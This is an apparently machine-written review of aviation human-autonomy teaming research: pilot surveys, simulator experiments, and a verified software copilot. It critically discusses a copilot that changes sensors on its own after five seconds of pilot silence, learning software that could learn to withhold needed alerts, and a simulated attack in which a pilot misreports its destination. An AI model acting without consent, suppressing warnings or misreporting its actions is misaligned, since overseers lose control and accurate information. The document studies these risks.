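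There are good reasons to expect delays. In the same NASA programme, Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated a day of drone deliveries with 60 flights, during which one drone's battery deteriorated. None of the monitoring arrangements they tried detected the problem perfectly. When the simulated team members were busier, they put off their checks, sometimes until it was too late. Responding to an alert takes a pilot less effort than remembering to make a check, but it still competes with her other tasks.

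*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines complete silence from the pilot. It treats silence as a fault in the pilot component, in which the alert is active but the pilot's reply stays "neutral". Three of the 2021 researchers, including Bhattacharyya and Davis, co-wrote the paper.

Two properties failed. The first, that the pilot answers alerts, is false by definition if she doesn't. The second limits the use of an unreliable sensor. AMASE produced a two-step counterexample. At the first step, the sensor in use is unreliable, a reliable alternative exists, and the pilot says nothing. At the second step, the error has grown, the pilot still hasn't answered, and the same sensor is in use. None of the three permitted explanations for using it applies, because the pilot hasn't disagreed,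 the fault is not new, and a replacement was available.

The 2021 contract made this result predictable, because the software treats silence the same as disagreement. Each rule is reasonable by itself. The software waits for an acknowledgement, and it doesn't act without the pilot's decision. But when the pilot says nothing, the two rules together leave a known fault in place indefinitely.

Ganeriwala and colleagues changed the software so that it can switch sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't reply within five seconds. It does so only if a reliable alternative is available and, apparently, only if the error is in the most serious range. For these errors, the design has moved from management by consent to management by exception, although the paper still describes the pilot as having ultimate authority. Switching a sensor without permission is fairly mild, since the pilot can presumably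 switch it back. Designers have proposed other policies for when the pilot doesn't reply, which give the machine more or less freedom.

The automatic switch does not yet have the same formal support as the original rules. It is absent from the counterexample, in which the bad sensor stays in use. The evidence for it comes from simulations in which the software ran without pilot input. It also conflicts with the 2021 contract, under which the sensor changes only if the pilot agrees. To verify the new design, somebody would have to add an exception for five seconds of silence and prove the properties again.

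Ganeriwala and colleagues don't explain why they chose five seconds. A pilot could easily spend that long reading back a clearance to a controller, and the software would treat her lack of reply as permission.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) made similar choices in *Plenty to FRET About*, which formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They used FRET, a NASA tool that converts a restricted form of English into logic, and ended up with 117 distinct requirements after splitting some and merging others. The original requirements contained vague words such as "timely", which became "within 5 ticks" of the model's clock in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. These numbers came from one expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, and an airline would presumably want a better basis for deciding how long a pilot may take to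 answer. The formalisation took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with the expert.

One of these requirements closely resembles the acknowledgement rule. When the robot detects a problem with the task, it must notify the user and request input before it continues. Chakraborty and colleagues translated this as a requirement to *request* input before continuing, which by itself doesn't make the robot wait for an answer. A robot that asked a question and immediately carried on would satisfy it.

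### Software that learns when to raise an alert

The other major change let the copilot learn when a pilot wants to hear about a fault. In the 2025 version, the software never alerts the pilot to normal differences between sensors and always alerts her to the largest ones. It learns her preference for the two levels in between, separately for each sensor. The learning program receives a reward when she accepts an alert and a penalty when she rejects one.

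Software that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, as Klein's group warned. The display reduces this problem by showing what the program has learned. A bar represents the size of the error, and each level is red if the software would issue an alert there and green if it would not. The display also gives the difference between sensors in terms a pilot can grasp at once, such as a block or "across town".

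The researchers trained the software with a scripted pilot, a program with fixed preferences. Neogi and colleagues describe 50 trials in which the software's preferences settled after about 35. The result depended on the starting values, and the researchers had no firm rule for when to stop training, which Neogi and colleagues call "more an art than a science". False alarms became less frequent when the software could learn different preferences for different phases of a flight.

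Tests with a scripted pilot can show that the learning method works but not what real pilots would teach the software. For example, one of the preferences in the 2025 paper was to be warned about smaller GPS errors but not larger ones, which a real pilot is unlikely to want.

Davis reports that the project proved each of the requirements again for the learning version. The proofs are reassuring about the exchange between pilot and software, but they are little evidence of whether the software learns sensible preferences. In the 2025 model, the contracts cover the alert and the reply, but not how a reply changes the likelihood of future alerts. A program could therefore satisfy all the contracts even after learning to stay silent about an error the pilot needed to know about.

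A mistaken disagreement also does more harm when the software learns from it. In the 2021 version, a pilot who wrongly rejected a warning kept a bad sensor in use until she changed her mind. In the learning version, the same mistake can also make the software less likely to warn her the next time an error of that size occurs. Once the warnings stop, she has nothing to accept or reject, so the software may never receive the feedback that would correct it. This problem was hidden in training because the researchers knew the scripted pilot's preferences in advance and could penalise the software for withholding a warning as well as for giving one.

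The software's designers limited this danger with a fixed rule. The software must alert the pilot to the largest errors, however often she has rejected its warnings.

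## What have pilots said about how automation should behave?

Most pilots want automation to ask before it acts, and nearly all want to be able to overrule it. They are more willing to let it act first when they are busy or when little is at stake. The claim that most pilots want automation to follow CRM rules comes from a single survey of 77 pilots, and we can learn little from it about support for either of the two rules. Pilots also may not perform well with the automation they prefer. In one simulator experiment, pilots often approved actions they should have refused.

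### A majority of 77 pilots

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who built the software copilot, mention a survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow CRM rules. They cite a 2017 conference paper by Aysen Taylor and Steven Cotter as the source. Taylor repeated the claim in 2018 and cited the same paper, so the later mentions add no new evidence.

Taylor and Cotter asked 77 pilots of highly automated aircraft 37 questions, and found that the answers to nine of them varied with age, flying hours or seat (captain or first officer). Older pilots, for example, were more likely to think that their company didn't let them fly by hand often enough. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce perhaps two to five such differences, so some of the nine are probably real, but relying on any one of them would be unwise.

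The abstract of the 2017 paper doesn't mention CRM rules. In the 2018 abstract, Taylor reports that "the majority" agreed, but doesn't give a percentage or the wording of the question. A majority of the 77 pilots could be as few as 39. Even with a random sample, that would be compatible with between about 40% and 62% of all such pilots agreeing. Neither abstract explains how Taylor and Cotter recruited the pilots, so pilots with strong opinions about automation may also have been overrepresented.

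Agreeing with CRM in general commits a pilot to very little. Airlines have taught CRM for decades, and a pilot who disagreed would almost be objecting to good teamwork. The pilots may also have had different rules in mind. One might want clearer explanations from automation, while another might want the two-communication rule, which would let software take over from a pilot who doesn't answer. The majority's agreement therefore doesn't show that they support waiting for acknowledgement or leaving the final decision to the pilot in command.

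Taylor also reported that, apparently among the same 77 pilots, 75 thought automation had made their work easier and 37% were sometimes surprised by what it did. Taylor took the surprises as a reason to make automation give better feedback and follow CRM principles. Better feedback would probably help, but a designer could provide it without using CRM.

### Asking first

For *Automation management strategies* (2000), Olson and Sarter asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation, a question much closer to the rule of final authority. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical.

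These conditions can conflict. A fire on board is urgent, which favours letting the automation act, but it is also critical, which favours asking the pilot. The later version of the software copilot raises the same difficulty because it changes sensors without an answer from the pilot, though apparently only for the most serious errors. Pilots might accept this because a colleague who doesn't answer is probably busy. They might equally object that a serious navigation error is exactly what they want to decide about themselves.

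Automation had surprised 78.2% of these pilots at some point. This is about twice Taylor's figure, but the questions differed. A pilot surprised once in a long career could report that to Olson and Sarter but might not count as "sometimes surprised" in Taylor's survey.

Many pilots also reported that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. Both complaints are possible because overriding works differently from one system to the next. On Eastern Flight 401, the captain may have switched off the altitude hold just by leaning on the control wheel. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes the opposite problem in the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue the landing while the autopilot trimmed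 it up, and the design at that time didn't let them overpower the autopilot with the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and hit the ground, killing 264 people.

Olson reports that over 75% of the override problems pilots described in a survey concerned reprogramming the automation, not taking over by hand. A disconnect button alone doesn't satisfy the rule of final authority, because a pilot who wants the automation to fly a different route has to enter that route first. If this takes two minutes and the turn is one minute away, the pilot must choose between flying the wrong route and flying without automation.

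Olson uses the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for the position of pilots who are responsible for a flight but can't take the actions it requires. He argues that automation can also undermine their authority by making recommendations too complex to check. He cites an experiment with a flight-planning aid that sometimes didn't account for where bad weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions even though they were free to refuse.

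### Three cockpits, three sets of opinions

*Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1995) surveyed 132 pilots of the most advanced airliners then in service. All flew for American airlines, 47 on the Boeing 747-400, 46 on the Airbus A320 and 39 on the Douglas MD-11. The airlines posted notices, and volunteers received $150 for completing a 34-page questionnaire. The response rate was high, with 132 of 160 questionnaires returned, but everyone on the mailing list had already volunteered.

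Thirteen of the questions used a five-point scale between a statement favouring automation that supports the pilot and one favouring full automation. The average was 3.53, with 5 as the most pilot-centred answer, so the preference for supportive automation was fairly mild. Pilots preferred automation that helps them solve problems to automation that solves problems by itself (3.86). They were almost unanimous that pilots would still be responsible for flying the aircraft in the future (4.9), but that question was about what was likely, not what they wanted. They leaned towards seeing pilot performance, rather than system design, as the biggest obstacle to safety.

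The three groups disagreed about envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within its safe limits, for example by preventing a stall. The A320 had protections that the pilot couldn't override, while the 747-400 only warned the pilot. The pilots had to choose between a system that warns the crew and one that prevents them from exceeding the limits. Boeing and Douglas pilots favoured the warning, averaging 3.45 and 3.59, while Airbus pilots leaned slightly towards prevention, at 2.67.

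Age is unlikely to explain the difference. The Douglas pilots were about ten years older than the Boeing pilots but gave much the same answer, while the Airbus pilots were close in age to the Boeing pilots but answered differently. It seems more likely that pilots approve of the arrangement they know, either because they have seen it work or because their training explained its advantages. Opinions collected before a new system is introduced may therefore underestimate how well pilots will come to accept it. Their later approval would be weak evidence that the system is safe, since pilots of both designs liked the one they had.

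The Airbus pilots' answer also qualifies the rule of final authority. Across the thirteen questions they were as pilot-centred as the others, but they slightly favoured letting a machine reject their commands in one narrow, well-defined situation. A human can be in overall command whether the aircraft gives a stall warning that the pilot can ignore or sets a limit that the pilot can't exceed, so a general question about who should be in charge wouldn't show which of these pilots prefer.

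Tenney and colleagues then had the pilots rank eleven qualities of good automation. "Dependable" came first and "predictable" second, followed by "simple" and "comprehensible". "Subordinate" came sixth, and eighth when the pilots ranked the qualities that make automation trustworthy. Perhaps they ranked it no higher because they took their authority for granted. Even so, a software copilot that always obeys but behaves unpredictably would lack one of the qualities these pilots ranked highest.

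The pilots rated shared control, where automation shares a task with them, and full automation, where it does the whole task, as equally promising (both averaged 3.79 out of 5), but they had fewer concerns about shared control. They expected full automation to reduce workload and fatigue more, but shared control to be much better at keeping them involved (4.14 against 3.15). Their main worries about full automation were complacency, fading skills, and more time looking down at the equipment.

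They also had more automation than they would ideally use in normal flight, particularly during climb, cruise and descent, and less than they wanted before departure, while taxiing, for communication, and whenever workload was high. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey similarly gave the automation more freedom when they were busy. The two surveys were five years apart and used different questions, so their agreement is reasonably good evidence that workload affects what pilots want.

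### Knowing when to be quiet

Pilots have said much less about acknowledgement than about authority. The closest concerns appear in AIhub's *What do pilots think of having more AI in the cockpit* (2021), where pilots feared that a digital assistant might distract them at a crucial moment. They wondered whether it could pick up the subtle emotional cues that tell human copilots when to speak up and when to be quiet. They also asked how they would verify or remember what it told them, and who would have access to the logs of their conversations.

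An acknowledgement rule could make the worry about logs worse. Each reply records that the pilot received a particular warning at a particular time, and an employer could later use that record against her. A pilot who knows this might answer more carefully, but she might also avoid asking the software anything that could make her look uncertain, which would defeat much of the purpose of two-way communication.

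Pilots' answers to Tenney and colleagues about existing cockpit alerts suggest another drawback. Pilots found the alerts extremely good at getting attention (4.87 out of 5) and generally trusted them (4.27). They gave lower scores for knowing immediately what the problem was (3.65) and for returning easily to what they had been doing (3.50). Pilots who reported more frequent alerts tended to trust them less (a correlation of about −0.33), and Tenney and colleagues suspected that false alarms were the reason.

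A software copilot that repeats a message until the pilot answers adds interruptions. The alert scores suggest that getting the pilot's attention is the easier part, at least with alarms as loud as those in an airliner. It would probably help more to make the problem clear the first time and then help the pilot resume the interrupted task, for example by showing the last completed checklist item.

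### Trust in AI

More recently, Miller, Holley and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025 for *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (2025). Three quarters were airline captains or first officers, and another 12% were flight instructors. The table groups the five possible answers into three, and its last column gives the percentage that Miller and colleagues cite when discussing each result.

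| Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Percentage in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important to be able to override AI and stay informed and engaged? | 93% | 6% | 1% | 99% |
| Is training on the specific AI system important? | 83% | 13% | 5% | 95.5% |
| Is it important to understand how AI makes decisions? | 79% | 15% | 6% | 94% |
| Do you trust AI to assist with pilot tasks? | 52% | 29% | 19% | 52% |
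| Are you confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions? | 35% | 39% | 27% | 73% |
| Are you confident in the safety and reliability of AI? | 33% | 39% | 29% | 71% |
| Would you trust AI to prevent a mistake without your intervention? | 25% | 39% | 36% | 25% |
| Would you trust an AI decision as much as a human one? | 17% | 36% | 47% | 17% |

Several percentages in the last column include neutral answers and others don't, which changes the meaning considerably in two cases. Only about a third of the pilots gave a positive answer when asked whether AI is safe or whether it makes good decisions, and most were unconvinced or undecided, so it isn't surprising that few trust it. Miller and colleagues include the neutral answers, conclude that most pilots consider AI safe and able to make good decisions, and then have to explain the low trust.

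93% of pilots wanted an override, but the question combined this with staying informed and engaged, so a pilot who cared mainly about being informed would have given the same answer. The question also didn't specify whether the AI should wait for consent or act until the pilot stops it, and both arrangements can include an override.

Pilots who want an override do not necessarily distrust AI. Since 93% wanted one and 52% trusted AI to assist them, at least 45% must have given both answers. The right to overrule the software may make it easier to trust, because a mistake then matters less. Trust was much lower where the pilot had less to do. Only a quarter would trust AI to prevent a mistake without their intervention, and one in six would trust its decision as much as a person's.

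It is less clear what the pilots understood by AI. The survey's introduction gave an existing ground proximity warning system as an example of simple AI, but warning a crew that the aircraft is too close to terrain is very different from negotiating a diversion with them. Only 61% of the pilots saw a clear distinction between AI and automated systems. A pilot thinking of a terrain warning and another thinking of a chatbot might both have answered "neutral" about reliability for unrelated reasons.

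The history of that warning system shows that pilots' trust can depend on how well a system performs. According to Miller and colleagues, US commercial aircraft had to carry the first version from 1974, but pilots didn't fully trust it because it detected only the terrain directly beneath the aircraft. In the 1990s, engineers produced a version that could also detect terrain ahead. The early distrust was therefore a fair judgement of what the equipment could do, and persuading pilots to trust it more would have been the wrong remedy.

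### Replacing the second pilot

In *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) surveyed 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots about flying with a smaller crew. Of these, 101 (80.8%) rejected the idea. On a five-point scale, acceptance averaged 2.12 for leaving one pilot alone during the cruise and 1.59 for having only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

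Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept a smaller crew, but the correlation was only 0.32, so trust accounts for about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Many pilots wrote that automation was valuable support but not a replacement for a second pilot. They emphasised emergencies, fatigue and the value of two people checking each other. Those who would consider flying alone during the cruise wanted very reliable automation whose behaviour they could follow, support from the ground and clear procedures.

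Kranich and colleagues found no significant correlation between job insecurity and acceptance (−0.07). This counts against job worries as the main reason for pilots' opposition, a common suspicion about the unions' campaign, but a smaller influence remains possible. With 125 people, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.10, and the measure of job insecurity was not very consistent even after the researchers removed a poorly performing item.

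Older pilots were slightly less accepting (−0.21), although flight experience made no significant difference. This is a little odd, because older pilots usually have more flying hours. Kranich and colleagues suggest that generations differ in their attitudes towards automation. If they are right, resistance could weaken as younger pilots replace older ones, but a single survey can't separate the effect of generation from the effect of ageing.

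The answers about crew size don't show how pilots want a software copilot to behave. One pilot may want software to wait for her consent and still insist on a human colleague beside her. Another may accept a smaller crew only if the software can act without her consent when she falls ill. Kranich and colleagues report no results on consent or final authority, so their survey can't show which position is more common.

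### Where the answers come from

In *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, Hutchins and colleagues question whether pilots' survey answers describe their experience. They took 15 statements from a 1989 survey by the psychologist Earl Wiener, added one of their own, and sent them to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a major US airline. They received 562 usable replies. Their draft gives both 2,909 and 2,029 as the number of surveys sent, so the response rate was either 19% or 28%.

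Hutchins and colleagues describe an Australian survey as covering 5,000 pilots, but according to the editors' introduction to Wiener (1999), *Transition to Glass*, the Australian report used data from only 1,268. Losses of this size are easy to overlook when researchers cite one another. Pilots who are annoyed or enthusiastic about automation may be more likely to reply to a survey than those who rarely think about it.

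The pilots' replies to the repeated statements closely resembled those of Wiener's pilots. Both groups mostly agreed among themselves on the same statements and split into two camps on the same others. Ten years had passed, the airline and the aircraft were different, and the pilots had more experience with automation. Hutchins and colleagues were astonished by this stability, since answers based on experience should have changed as the experience did.

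Hutchins and colleagues then interviewed pilots at another airline who were about to train on the Airbus A319 and A320 but had not yet flown them. Some had flown other automated aircraft and others hadn't, but both groups had the same concerns. A typical concern was that the automation does everything, leaving the pilot with nothing to do, so skills erode. The researchers concluded that pilots draw on shared beliefs about automation when they answer surveys, as well as on what they have learned from flying.

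To test this, they used the interviews to predict whether each survey statement would unite or divide pilots. For example, they expected pilots to respond similarly to "I use the automation mainly because my company wants me to", because pilots take pride in deciding for themselves. They expected "Sometimes I feel more like a button pusher than a pilot" to divide opinion, because it offends that pride but also matches a common complaint. They made ten predictions and counted nine as correct.

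Guessing by coin toss would do this well only about once in a hundred attempts. But Hutchins and colleagues had collected and examined the survey answers before they made the predictions. They also predicted only the general pattern of the answers, not how many pilots would agree. The test makes it plausible that shared beliefs influence the answers, but it doesn't show how much. The difference between Airbus and Boeing pilots suggests that something more specific also matters, though this could be each group's training rather than its flying experience.

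Their criticism applies especially to the question about CRM rules. Pilots learn in training that CRM is good practice, so most would presumably agree that automation should follow it, even if they had never wanted an autopilot to behave differently. Olson and Sarter's question is less vulnerable to this criticism, because shared beliefs about a pilot's authority could produce a preference for consent but don't as easily explain why that preference weakens under time pressure.

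Pilots also don't always do what they know they are supposed to do. Their training requires them to check the display that shows the autopilot's mode, but one pilot told Hutchins and colleagues, "I press the button and the houses get smaller, that's enough for me." Helmreich's observers had found that pilots didn't always check flight computer entries as they were supposed to, either. Hutchins and colleagues advise anyone who wants to know how pilots use automation to watch them fly.

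Pilots' attitudes still matter to designers, even if they are a poor record of behaviour. Kranich and colleagues cite research in which technically reliable systems failed in practice because operators considered them unsafe or couldn't follow what the systems were doing. Surveys can help designers spot such rejection early, but they can't show whether the arrangement pilots prefer would work.

### Approving what they should have refused

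*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested the arrangement that pilots had preferred. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed how to carry out the instructions, and the pilots could refuse. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals. In others, the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

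The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead. They did worse under time pressure or when the fault was in how the automation carried out the instruction. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do.

In Olson's doctoral research, automation loaded written air traffic control instructions directly into the flight computer and autopilot controls. One instruction was to "descend" to an altitude that was actually above the aircraft. Pilots using the automation were less likely to notice the error because it had left them less aware of their current altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was doing what they had allowed it to do.

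Olson also reports that pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's inappropriate behaviour. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. This is plausible, but the sample was small, so each experience group contained very few pilots.

Olson and Sarter didn't compare management by consent with management by exception, so their experiment doesn't show that pilots are wrong to prefer consent. A pilot who overlooks a conflict when the automation needs approval would probably also overlook it when the automation only allows time to object. Consent at least guarantees that the automation waits for approval before acting. But the pilots in the survey wanted consent because it gave them control, and they have very little control if they approve an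 action without noticing what is wrong with it.

Pilots in the simulator were worst at noticing conflicts under time pressure, which is also when pilots have wanted the automation to have more freedom. The wish is reasonable, because answering requests takes attention that a busy pilot needs elsewhere. But asking pilots less often would give them fewer chances to catch a bad proposal, without making the proposals any better.

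A better request for consent could help pilots catch the conflicts they missed most. If a pilot asks for a lower altitude and the automation also intends to change the speed, a pilot who sees only the new altitude may approve a speed change they haven't considered. The request could list every change and highlight those the pilot didn't ask for: "Descend to 11,000 feet. Also reduces speed to 250 knots." For the instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, the request could show the current altitude beside the new one and state that the aircraft will climb.

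## Do human-machine teams work better when the machine communicates like a crew member?

Pilots and dispatchers tend to prefer automation that gives reasons and makes clear who does what, but experiments have found few matching improvements in performance, workload or situation awareness. In one large experiment, teams with a software pilot scored about the same overall as teams of beginners, and well below teams whose pilot was a trained experimenter. Most experiments changed several features at once, which makes it impossible to attribute an improvement to acknowledgement or final authority alone.

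### Rating a crew member

Examiners already rate pilots' teamwork with NOTECHS ("non-technical skills"), a scale introduced in the late 1990s. Its four categories are cooperation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision making. These contain fifteen elements, such as supporting others or generating options, each with examples of good and poor behaviour. Under "considering others", the good behaviour is helping a colleague in a demanding situation, and the poor behaviour is hesitating to offer help.

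The examiner grades each element from very poor to very good and may judge only what the pilot visibly does, not personality or attitude. To call a skill unacceptable, the examiner must explain how the behaviour compromised safety. These rules protect pilots from arbitrary grades, but they also allow a pilot who leaves a message unanswered to pass if the omission causes no harm.

In *Using a Crew Resource Management Framework to Develop Human-Autonomy Teaming Measures*, Matessa (2017) adapted the scale to machines. He kept the four categories and thirteen of the fifteen elements. Unfortunately, he dropped conflict solving, even though a pilot and a software copilot will sometimes disagree.

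Matessa describes the machine on three numbered scales. M1 to M10 show how much it does on its own initiative. S1 to S3 show whether it perceives, understands or predicts a situation. D1 to D4 show how far it gets in making a decision, from identifying the problem to reviewing the outcome. The letters C, M, S and D without numbers show what passes between the partners.

Suppose one pilot and a software copilot are flying to Boston. The software calculates that snow will probably close the airport before they arrive. The pilot is on the radio, so the software waits until she finishes. It then recommends Providence, 30 minutes away, where they would land with 6,000 pounds of fuel, and offers to set up the route. She asks about Hartford. The software answers that it is eight minutes farther and would leave 5,300 pounds. She chooses Providence and gets clearance, and the software reads the route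 back to her before turning the plane. The following scores apply Matessa's definitions to this invented exchange.

| Code | What it records | In the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | The machine predicts what will happen | It forecasts the closure and the fuel at landing |
| M5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the human approves | It recommends Providence and waits |
| D3 | The machine selects an option | It picks Providence from the airports within reach |
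| C | One partner considers the other's condition or offers help | It lets her finish the radio call |
| M | One partner states a plan or shares out tasks | It offers to set up the route |
| S | The partners check each other | It reads back the route |
| D | One partner asks the other for options | She asks about Hartford |

If the software had given the pilot 30 seconds to object and then turned by itself, the code would have been M6 instead of M5. Matessa gives M6 to a drone that avoids other traffic when its operator doesn't react in time. The codes therefore capture the rule of final authority quite well, but they don't record acknowledgement, so the scores would have been the same if the pilot had answered "stand by" or not answered at all.

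The codes also record what the machine does without rating how well it does it. Software that got the fuel wrong by 3,000 pounds would still earn S3, whereas a NOTECHS examiner would mark a pilot down for the same mistake. Matessa suggests using the measures both to design test scenarios and to evaluate systems, but they seem better suited to designing scenarios. His examples are worked cases rather than flights, so they can't show whether teams with a particular score are safer.

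### Giving reasons for a diversion

After people complained about a planning tool that ranked airports for diverting aircraft, NASA researchers began adding crew-like features to it. One user told Battiste and colleagues that it wasn't always clear if weather, distance or time came first, and so relied on personal judgement.

The new version had three main additions. The user began by calling a "play", such as "medical emergency", which brought up a checklist showing the person's tasks in white and the software's in blue. A table gave the reasons for each recommendation in familiar units such as nautical miles. Sliders showed each factor's weight, and the user could move them and ask for a new ranking. In one medical emergency, the tool ranked Cheyenne above Denver, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three miles from the airport. A user who thought flying time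 mattered more could change the weights and see whether Denver moved up.

Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested this package in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* with four dispatchers and two airline pilots, who followed up to 30 simulated aircraft from the ground. Each participant worked for 50 minutes with the package and 50 without it, handling about six diversions each time. The version without the package still ranked the airports and showed some of its reasoning.

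Participants were more confident that they had chosen suitable diversions with the additions than without them (7.83 against 6.33 on a nine-point scale). This was the only significant difference among five comparisons from the questionnaires after each session. Participants also found the software's recommendations somewhat more acceptable with the additions (6.67 against 5.33), but with six people that difference could easily be chance. When Brandt and colleagues asked which version they preferred, all six chose the one with the additions.

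Greater confidence is useful only if the choices are at least as good, and these ratings don't measure that. Battiste's group reports that workload was lower with the additions, according to both participants' ratings and measurements of their gaze. But participants took longer to send new routes to the aircraft, even when they hadn't changed the software's recommendation, possibly because they were reading the reasons.

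NASA then moved the tools to a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three short flights with the additions and three without, and a problem arose on every flight. The additions made no significant difference to how long the pilots took to resolve the problem, or to their workload or situation awareness. Battiste and colleagues found no difference in trust either. The pilots still preferred the version with the additions and said it reduced their workload, although their ratings after each flight showed no reduction.

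The workload questionnaire did distinguish between events, with scores averaging 46 for the most serious and about 33 for the others. It would probably have detected a benefit of that size, but with only twelve pilots it could have missed a smaller one. The trust result is harder to interpret, because *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that questionnaires designed for people or for ordinary automation may miss features specific to human-machine teams.

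Another explanation is that many pilots barely used the additions. Five of the twelve never moved the sliders, and two more moved them on only one flight. The electronic checklist had a clearer effect. Pilots spent 10% of their time on paper documents with it and 18% without it. In the most serious events, four pilots accepted the software's first choice when they could see its reasons, compared with six when they couldn't. These numbers are too small to mean much, but a drop in acceptance isn't necessarily a failure, because a pilot who can see a weak reason ought to reject the recommendation more often.

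In both versions, the pilot had to acknowledge the alert before the software offered its plays, and the pilot decided where to go. The experiment therefore couldn't test either rule. It tested other parts of crew resource management, mainly giving reasons and dividing up the work.

### Software in the pilot's seat

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) replaced a human team member with software. Their teams operated a simulated drone that photographed targets. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the details, the pilot and the photographer agreed on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. Team members communicated only by text message.

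Thirty teams each flew five 40-minute missions. In ten teams, the pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and reasoning. In another ten, it was a person new to the task. In the remaining ten, it was an experimenter who followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right moments.

| Average | Software pilot | Beginner pilot | Experimenter pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
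| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the experiment, concludes that the software's teams performed as well at the mission level as the beginners' teams. The difference in team score was not significant (p = 0.18), but with only ten teams in each group, this is weak evidence that they performed equally well.

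The comparison also makes the software look better than it was. In four of its fifty missions, the program stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. This is defensible if the question is how a working program affects a team, but an airline would want to count the failures.

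Poor flying doesn't seem to be the whole problem. In 120 trial runs with simple simulated teammates, the program averaged 889 as a pilot, well above the beginners. With real people, it averaged 608, and its score fell over the first four missions while the beginners improved. A software copilot developed with a scripted pilot, as the learning copilot was, may also do worse with real people.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the software's teams pulled information (asked for it) more than they pushed it (volunteered it), but their counts suggest that these teams communicated less overall. They gave the fewest status updates and also asked the fewest questions about each other's status, averaging 5.5 in the first mission compared with 14.2 for the beginners' teams. By the fifth mission, the beginners' teams had roughly halved their questions to 7.4, apparently because they had learned to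 tell each other things unprompted, while the software's teams still asked 5.8.

The experimenter's teams come closest to showing that good crew communication helps. They did best on every measure of performance, and their odds of coping with a surprise, such as a new target, were about four times those of the beginners' teams. But the experimenter also knew the task and flew better than the beginners, so some of the advantage must come from skill. The experiment can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of the well-timed questions.

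Another complication is that the program could not reliably handle the variety of ordinary messages, so its teammates had to follow a template when writing to it. Current language models would handle such messages far better, but the finding about volunteering information is probably less outdated than this limitation.

The experiment also doesn't show whether acknowledgement helped. The observers counted "roger that" as positive communication, in the same category as offers of help, and the researchers didn't vary whether a message needed a reply.

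### Believing that the pilot is a machine

In an earlier experiment with the same task, Cooke and colleagues gave all twenty teams a human pilot in a separate room but told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. Team scores were almost identical, at about 259 for teams that knew the pilot was human and 256 for the others. People who thought the pilot was synthetic liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission.

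They also gave more suggestions (696 against 511), which the researchers interpret as a need to control automation. The overall difference wasn't significant in the original analysis, although *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) later lists it among its findings. That paper also reports that teams who believed the pilot was synthetic planned less and handled individual targets less efficiently. So the belief may have made people more satisfied with the pilot but slightly worse at working together.

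It isn't certain how many participants believed the pilot was a machine. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes. The researchers admit that the question was leading, and some participants may have realised the pilot was human only when they heard it.

In this experiment, the researchers interrupted messages between certain teammates to see how the teams would react, but the teams mostly didn't notice. People expect delays in a text chat, so teammates couldn't tell from silence that a message had failed to arrive. In another experiment by the same group, a message waited 10.5 seconds on average before the recipient opened it. A team that required a reply to each important message would probably have noticed the breakdowns sooner, though nobody tested this.

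### When the synthetic pilot fails

In the third experiment that Demir and colleagues describe, the researchers introduced failures. Twenty teams flew ten missions with a "synthetic" pilot who was really a trained experimenter using a limited vocabulary. Sometimes a display lost information, or the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a site known to be dangerous while claiming to be going somewhere else.

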